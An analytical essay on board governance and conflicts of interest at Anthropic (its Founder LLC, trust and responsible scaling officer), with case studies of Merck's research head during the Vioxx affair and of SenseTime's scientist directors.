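As a member of the LLC, Kaplan has one vote in seven on how to cast the founders' share, and stockholders usually elect directors only once a year. His membership does not entitle him to see the board's papers or speak at its meetings, which a director can do. If he thinks the chief executive has misled the board about a safety test, he can tell a director, as any employee could. But he cannot provide a vote the board needs to remove the chief executive, as Ilya Sutskever did at OpenAI.

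Because Kaplan is not on the board, he avoids some of the conflicts of interest that directors face. He has no board vote on his department's budget or on whether to accept his own assurance that a model is safe. The outside directors can question him and then discuss his answers without him.

But outside directors in the general seats also depend on the founders, because each needs the support of four founders to keep the seat. If one of these directors doubts Kaplan's evidence about a new model, she is questioning one of the seven founders who decide whether she stays, and the other six are his longtime colleagues. Directors chosen by the trust do not face this pressure, so they are the better choice for a committee that reviews research.

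It is less clear whether the arrangement makes researchers more candid. A founder with a secure vote on the chief executive's board seat has some protection that other employees lack. But the rules for losing membership of the LLC are as important as the majority rule, because if dismissal from Anthropic also ended a founder's membership, the chief executive could weaken an opponent's vote by firing them.

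### The responsible scaling officer

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy sets out the tests and safeguards the company applies as its models become more capable. In October 2024 the company announced that Kaplan would replace McCandlish as responsible scaling officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy. Both men are in the Founder LLC. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and it is uncertain whether Kaplan still held the post in December 2026.

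Under the 2024 policy, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's test results and safeguards were good enough for release. The officer also handled staff reports of possible breaches and had to tell the board about serious ones. Staff could take a complaint about the officer to a director. The officer and the chief executive proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the trust.

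A release thus needed two approvals, but they were hardly independent, because Kaplan was also chief science officer and worked for Dario Amodei. To block a release Amodei wanted, Kaplan had to refuse his boss. The officer's duty to inform the board covered only breaches of the policy, and a generous reading of an ambiguous test result may not be a breach.

As chief science officer, Kaplan helps decide how the company builds its models, and then, as scaling officer, whether they are safe enough. This is not strictly self-review, because he does not judge the work as a director, but it raises the same problem below board level. He may know more about the models than anyone else who could be scaling officer, but he may also share the blind spots of the people who built them.

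His shares add a financial conflict. At the offering price, his 240 million shares were worth almost $20 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave him about $4 billion. If a delayed release cut the share price by 5%, he would lose about $1 billion on the whole stake, or $200 million on the part he plans to keep.

Anthropic's record in May 2025 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such an officer. That month it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 although it had not established that the model required them, a cautious decision that had some downside for the company. Shortly before, it had narrowed its security standard to exclude some attacks by insiders. The change may have been sensible, but it made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it.

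The simplest improvement would be for the safety and risk committee to appoint the officer and set their pay. The committee could also choose outside experts to repeat some of the tests. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators work inside the company. They would be a better check if they could report to the trust's directors without going through Kaplan or Amodei.

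### Can the founders overrule the trust?

Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan, describes the LLC as a way to insulate the founders from market forces. A founder with ordinary shares might have to choose between keeping control and giving the shares to charity. The Class F share's votes do not depend on how much stock the founders own, so they can give stock away without losing control. The trust, which has no financial stake, is supposed to keep the founders from misusing their independence.

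This is a reasonable answer to pressure from investors, who might want a profitable model released early. It is less convincing as protection against the founders' own mistakes. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that technology companies with several classes of shares have outperformed comparable stocks after listing. But those figures measure returns to stockholders, and founders of unusually promising companies may be the ones who can demand extra votes.

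Critics have doubted the trust's power for years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it on terms that Anthropic had not published. In June, Fortune (2026) described a law paper that considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. According to the post by loops, the charter before the listing let stockholders convert the trust's special stock into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent, so any power to override the trust had to come from the trust agreement, which was still not public on October 7. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also called the trust opaque.

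The listing changed who might be able to overrule the trust. Anthropic gave employees other than the co-founders a new Class E stock, which has no economic rights and carries voting rights only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, that power has moved from outside investors, who mostly want a return, to people who know the research and may care about its risks. But these people also work for the chief executive, and many own ordinary shares.

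Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. Formally, four directors chosen by the trust can. If they dismissed Dario Amodei for insisting on releasing a model they considered unsafe, the founders could not reverse the decision through the general vote, which fills only three seats. But Anthropic's employees may have a vote, which OpenAI's lacked when most of them threatened to resign in support of Sam Altman. If most of Anthropic's staff sided with Amodei, they and the founders might use their joint power against the trust to get a board that would reinstate him.

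That vote could reverse a bad decision by four outsiders who had misunderstood the evidence, but it could also protect a popular chief executive from directors who had judged the evidence correctly. Knowing that such a vote was possible, the trust's directors might hesitate to dismiss him if they expected the founders and staff to bring him back.

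## Research heads as directors at Merck and SenseTime

Merck, the American drug company, and SenseTime, an AI company listed in Hong Kong, gave their research heads ordinary board seats, whereas most of Anthropic's senior researchers influence its board from outside. Merck's research head was a director while the company sold Vioxx, a painkiller it withdrew in 2004 because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. His own laboratories had developed Vioxx, so as a director he was reviewing his own work while people questioned the drug's safety.

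### Edward Scolnick and the VIGOR trial

Edward Scolnick ran Merck Research Laboratories from 1985 to 2002 and sat on the company's board from 1997 to 2002. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, one of which helps protect the stomach. Merck designed Vioxx to block only the other enzyme, so it expected the drug to cause fewer ulcers.

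The VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. About half took each drug, with Vioxx given at twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. The Vioxx group had roughly half as many serious stomach and bowel problems, but 20 people in that group had heart attacks (about 0.5%), compared with 4 in the naproxen group (about 0.1%).

The November 2000 paper on the trial in the New England Journal of Medicine included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. The journal's editors criticised the omission five years later, and the Merck scientists who co-wrote the paper replied that the other three came after a cut-off date set in advance.

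VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen would have prevented 16 of about 20 heart attacks expected in its group, or 80%. Aspirin, which doctors prescribe to prevent heart attacks, prevents fewer than half. But the trial recorded few heart attacks, and the paper's margin of error included a protective effect as small as about 30%. A careful reader could have concluded that the naproxen explanation was possible but doubtful, and that Merck needed to test it.

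On March 9, 2000, after seeing the results, Scolnick emailed colleagues that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there". He noted that they were rare, but called the effect "mechanism based as we worried it was", meaning he thought the way Vioxx worked was the cause. Merck publicly favoured the naproxen explanation, and Scolnick later testified that he had come to accept it after reviewing other data, including trials comparing Vioxx with a placebo. He may have changed his mind sincerely, but the naproxen explanation was much more convenient for the head of the laboratories that had developed the drug.

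A Merck trial testing whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps largely settled the question. Heart attacks and strokes were about twice as common on Vioxx as on a placebo, a difference that naproxen could not explain. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, nearly two years after Scolnick had stepped down. Vioxx was then bringing in $2.5 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*.

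### The Martin Report

Merck's board then ordered a review to "ensure that the company acted in an appropriate and ethical manner", according to Pink Sheet's *Merck Board Creates Committee To Review Vioxx Withdrawal*. A special committee of six outside directors hired John Martin, a lawyer at Debevoise & Plimpton and former federal judge. His investigation took 20 months and cost Merck $21 million.

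Merck released the Martin Report on September 6, 2006. Martin did not endorse everything employees had done, but he found that senior management had acted with integrity. According to FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"*, he and his colleagues saw "no basis" for the claim that senior officials had knowingly put patients at risk to protect profits. They were more critical of the sales force. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Merck Did Nothing Wrong, Martin Report Says* describes tactics employees had proposed for winning over doctors they considered hostile to Vioxx.

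Critics doubted that a law firm would find against the company paying it. Jay Gould, a securities lawyer with no part in the Vioxx litigation, told the Los Angeles Times, "We're not paid to be impartial." Martin cited the report's length as evidence of independence and said the committee would not have hesitated to act on bad findings, according to Claims Journal (2006). William Bowen, the director who chaired the committee, said Merck had no influence on the conclusions. He added that Martin had produced unfavourable findings in an earlier corporate investigation they had worked on together.

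Martin's earlier findings are better evidence of independence than the length of his report. But one of his partners acknowledged that nobody had directly asked the investigators whether they had conflicts of interest with Merck, and said professional ethics would have required them to disclose any. Merck also had a lot at stake. It had won four Vioxx trials and lost four when the report came out, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American claims without admitting fault.

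Bowen also had a conflict, because he had been a director throughout Scolnick's time on the board and was supervising an inquiry into a period when he was responsible for overseeing management. Outside directors can therefore end up reviewing their own work too. A committee of people who had joined after 2002 would have been more convincing.

The inquiry's scope matters more than who paid for it. Bowen said the board mainly wanted to know whether senior people had "knowingly" put patients at risk in ways they should not have. A research head who sincerely but wrongly believed that naproxen explained the result would pass that test, but the other directors would still have relied on his mistaken judgement about a drug his own laboratories had developed.

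### Did Scolnick's seat help the outside directors?

Scolnick knew the result by March 9, 2000. The outside directors could have known by March 27 at the latest, when Merck announced it in a press release. In 2001, a committee advising the Food and Drug Administration discussed the heart risk in February, the New York Times covered it in May, and a medical journal published an analysis in August. The directors could therefore learn about the heart attacks without an insider. Scolnick could have added his first interpretation of the result, but it is not clear whether he ever shared it with them.

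There is also little sign that Scolnick had information that Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, would have wanted to keep from the board. The two men do not seem to have disagreed about Vioxx, and both had good reason to want it to succeed.

Scolnick's seat probably had little effect on which facts reached the board, since his laboratories would have supplied the evidence anyway. But it may have made the outside directors more willing to trust his interpretation. They had worked with him for three years, and under him Merck had developed successful drugs for HIV, asthma and osteoporosis. Trusting him was reasonable in general but risky on this question, because he had so much at stake.

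Two of the outside directors, William Kelley and Samuel Thier, were physicians who had run large academic medical institutions. They were able to ask how much of the difference naproxen could plausibly account for, so lack of expertise does not fully explain any failure to challenge him. But even a doctor on the board sees the research department's summary and has a few hours to discuss it along with everything else on the agenda.

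The outside directors could have hired cardiologists with no ties to Scolnick to examine the VIGOR data and recommend a trial to determine whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. They might also have accepted the naproxen explanation. The Food and Drug Administration saw the same data and kept Vioxx on the market, though it had Merck add the results to the label in 2002. Still, a second opinion in 2000 would have cost far less than the $21 million the board spent investigating what had happened.

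### SenseTime's scientists and their shares

SenseTime sells computer vision software, large AI models and the computing power to run them. Scientists have been on its board since it listed in Hong Kong in December 2021. Its executive directors, Hong Kong's term for inside directors, then included Tang Xiao'ou and Wang Xiaogang. Tang, a co-founder, died two years later. Lin Dahua, another co-founder, joined the board between December 2023 and March 2025.

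SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025* describes Wang as chief scientist, responsible for supervising the research team, and Lin as chief scientist for AI infrastructure and large models, responsible for planning research and development in those areas. The company has since changed their titles, and *Corporate Governance*, on its website, lists Wang as chief technology officer and Lin as chief scientist. Both were still directors. Both have held professorships at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, which should make it easier for them to find work if they fall out with the chief executive, Xu Li.

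Xu and Wang hold Class A shares, which carry ten votes each on most matters. Everyone else, including Lin, has one vote per share. The table shows their holdings at the end of 2025.

| Director | Shares owned | Share of the company | Share of votes on most matters | Further shares not yet vested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu Li | 857 million | 2.1% | 7.6% | 600 million |
| Wang Xiaogang | 534 million | 1.3% | 5.7% | 200 million |
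| Lin Dahua | 98 million | 0.2% | 0.2% | 200 million |

The extra votes depend on staying on the board. Xu Bing, another co-founder, lost his extra votes when he stepped down as a director in June 2025. If Wang had left at the end of that year, his share of the votes would have fallen from 5.7% to about 1.2%. That gives him a personal reason to keep his seat, and Xu Li sits on the committee that recommends directors for re-election. A chief scientist who criticises the chief executive might therefore risk losing his extra votes as well as his job.

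The unvested shares create a similar dependence. SenseTime granted them in September 2025, and they vest between 2026 and 2031 if the recipients meet performance targets, which the board or its representative sets at its "absolute discretion". Wang and Lin were each granted 200 million shares, worth about HK$410 million at the share price before the grant. The remuneration committee that approved the grants consisted of two independent directors and Xu, who was receiving 600 million shares himself. The stockholders also approved the grants, which is a useful check on the size of the awards but not on who judges the scientists' performance afterwards.

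Wang also has a more conventional conflict. He owns 14.45% of Chengdu Xinzhouruishi, which makes security products using visual processing, and SenseTime owns another 13.5%. The annual report discloses his stake as an interest in a competing business. Recusal can handle this conflict because it involves a single known company.

### One independent director in three

Hong Kong requires at least three of a listed company's directors, and at least a third of its board, to be independent (Lung and Yeung, 2026, *Corporate Governance 2026*). A nine-member board therefore needs at least three independent directors, compared with the five that Nasdaq's majority rule would usually require.

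Three of SenseTime's nine directors are independent, which is the minimum. They are Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University who chairs a national committee on AI governance; Frank Lyn, a former partner at the accounting firm PwC; and Duncan Chiu, a Hong Kong legislator. Fan Yuanyuan, a private equity investor, is a non-executive director whom the company does not class as independent.

| Date | Executives | Non-executive, not independent | Independent | Independent share |
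|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 43% |
| March 15, 2025 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 29% |
| May 30, 2025 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 38% |
| June 26, 2025 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 33% |

The December 2023 figures come from SenseTime's *List of Directors and Their Roles and Functions*. The 2025 list shows that Li Wei's resignation in March 2025 left the board with two independent directors out of seven. The company broke the rule for about eleven weeks, until Chiu joined. A month later it added two executives and lost one, which reduced the independent share to the minimum.

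Executives now hold five of the nine seats, whereas they never held a majority at OpenAI. If the four other directors wanted to dismiss Xu as chief executive and all nine voted, they would need a fifth vote from an executive who worked for him. Wang or Lin could cast that deciding vote, as Sutskever did in 2023. Hong Kong's rule ensures that independent directors can speak at board meetings, but it does not give them enough votes to act alone.

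Hong Kong's listing rules give stockholders some protection. Every share has one vote on a few decisions, including appointing and removing independent directors, so Wang's extra votes don't count there.

### Who reviews the research?

Wang and Lin sit on none of the board's four committees. Hong Kong's rules bar executives from the audit committee and the corporate governance committee, which oversees conflicts of interest involving the holders of extra votes. The rules allow executives on the remuneration and nomination committees, and Xu sits on both, but the company chose to leave the two scientists off. This keeps them from voting in committee on each other's pay but leaves Xu as the only executive there to describe their work.

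None of the four committees has a stated duty to review research or model safety. The corporate governance committee, whose three members are all independent, comes closest. According to SenseTime's *2025 Sustainability Report*, it oversees environmental, social and governance matters for the board, and the company's strategy in that area includes AI ethics. But the committee met only twice in 2025, and the main tasks it reported were checking policies, conflicts, share grants and compliance with the listing rules, not examining whether particular models were safe.

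A separate AI Ethics and Governance Committee has a more direct role. SenseTime's *AI Ethics and Governance* says it reviews the algorithms, data and social impact of product lines. Its members are senior managers and outside experts rather than independent directors, and an earlier SenseTime account listed four managers and two academics. The board or any two of the committee's internal members can nominate an outside expert, so managers can propose people who review their products.

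Outside experts could still catch mistakes that the researchers missed. They would be a stronger check on Wang and Lin if the independent directors chose them and received their findings directly. Xue would be a natural choice to lead this, given his background in AI governance.

Xu is both chairman and chief executive, which departs from Hong Kong's governance code. The company says this allows faster decisions. In 2025, as chairman, he held a meeting with the independent directors without the other directors present. Wang and Lin were therefore absent, but Xu, whom the independent directors most need to discuss, was there. They can speak more freely in the corporate governance committee, because all three independent directors sit on it and Xu does not.

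### What litigation reveals and annual reports leave out

Merck's record is detailed because lawyers and legislators forced the company to hand over documents. The Wall Street Journal published Scolnick's email in November 2004, the same month the Senate Finance Committee held a hearing on Vioxx. The printed record of that hearing, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2004), runs to more than 960 pages. Without these inquiries, the public would probably know only that Merck had a respected research head on a board with a large majority of outsiders.

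SenseTime's annual report shows that its board met eight times in 2025 and that Wang and Lin attended every meeting. The directors considered 31 proposals at those meetings, according to the sustainability report. But neither document shows whether a scientist ever opposed Xu, whether an independent director questioned a safety test, or whether the board changed a research plan as a result. The lack of any reported dispute could mean that the directors work well together or that nobody challenges the chief executive.

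Merck's record is also biased because it comes from lawsuits, which are usually filed after someone has been harmed. If Scolnick had persuaded the board in March 2000 to stop selling Vioxx until it had been tested against a placebo, there might have been no court trials and no published emails. Research heads who use a board seat to prevent a disaster leave much less evidence than those who fail to prevent one.
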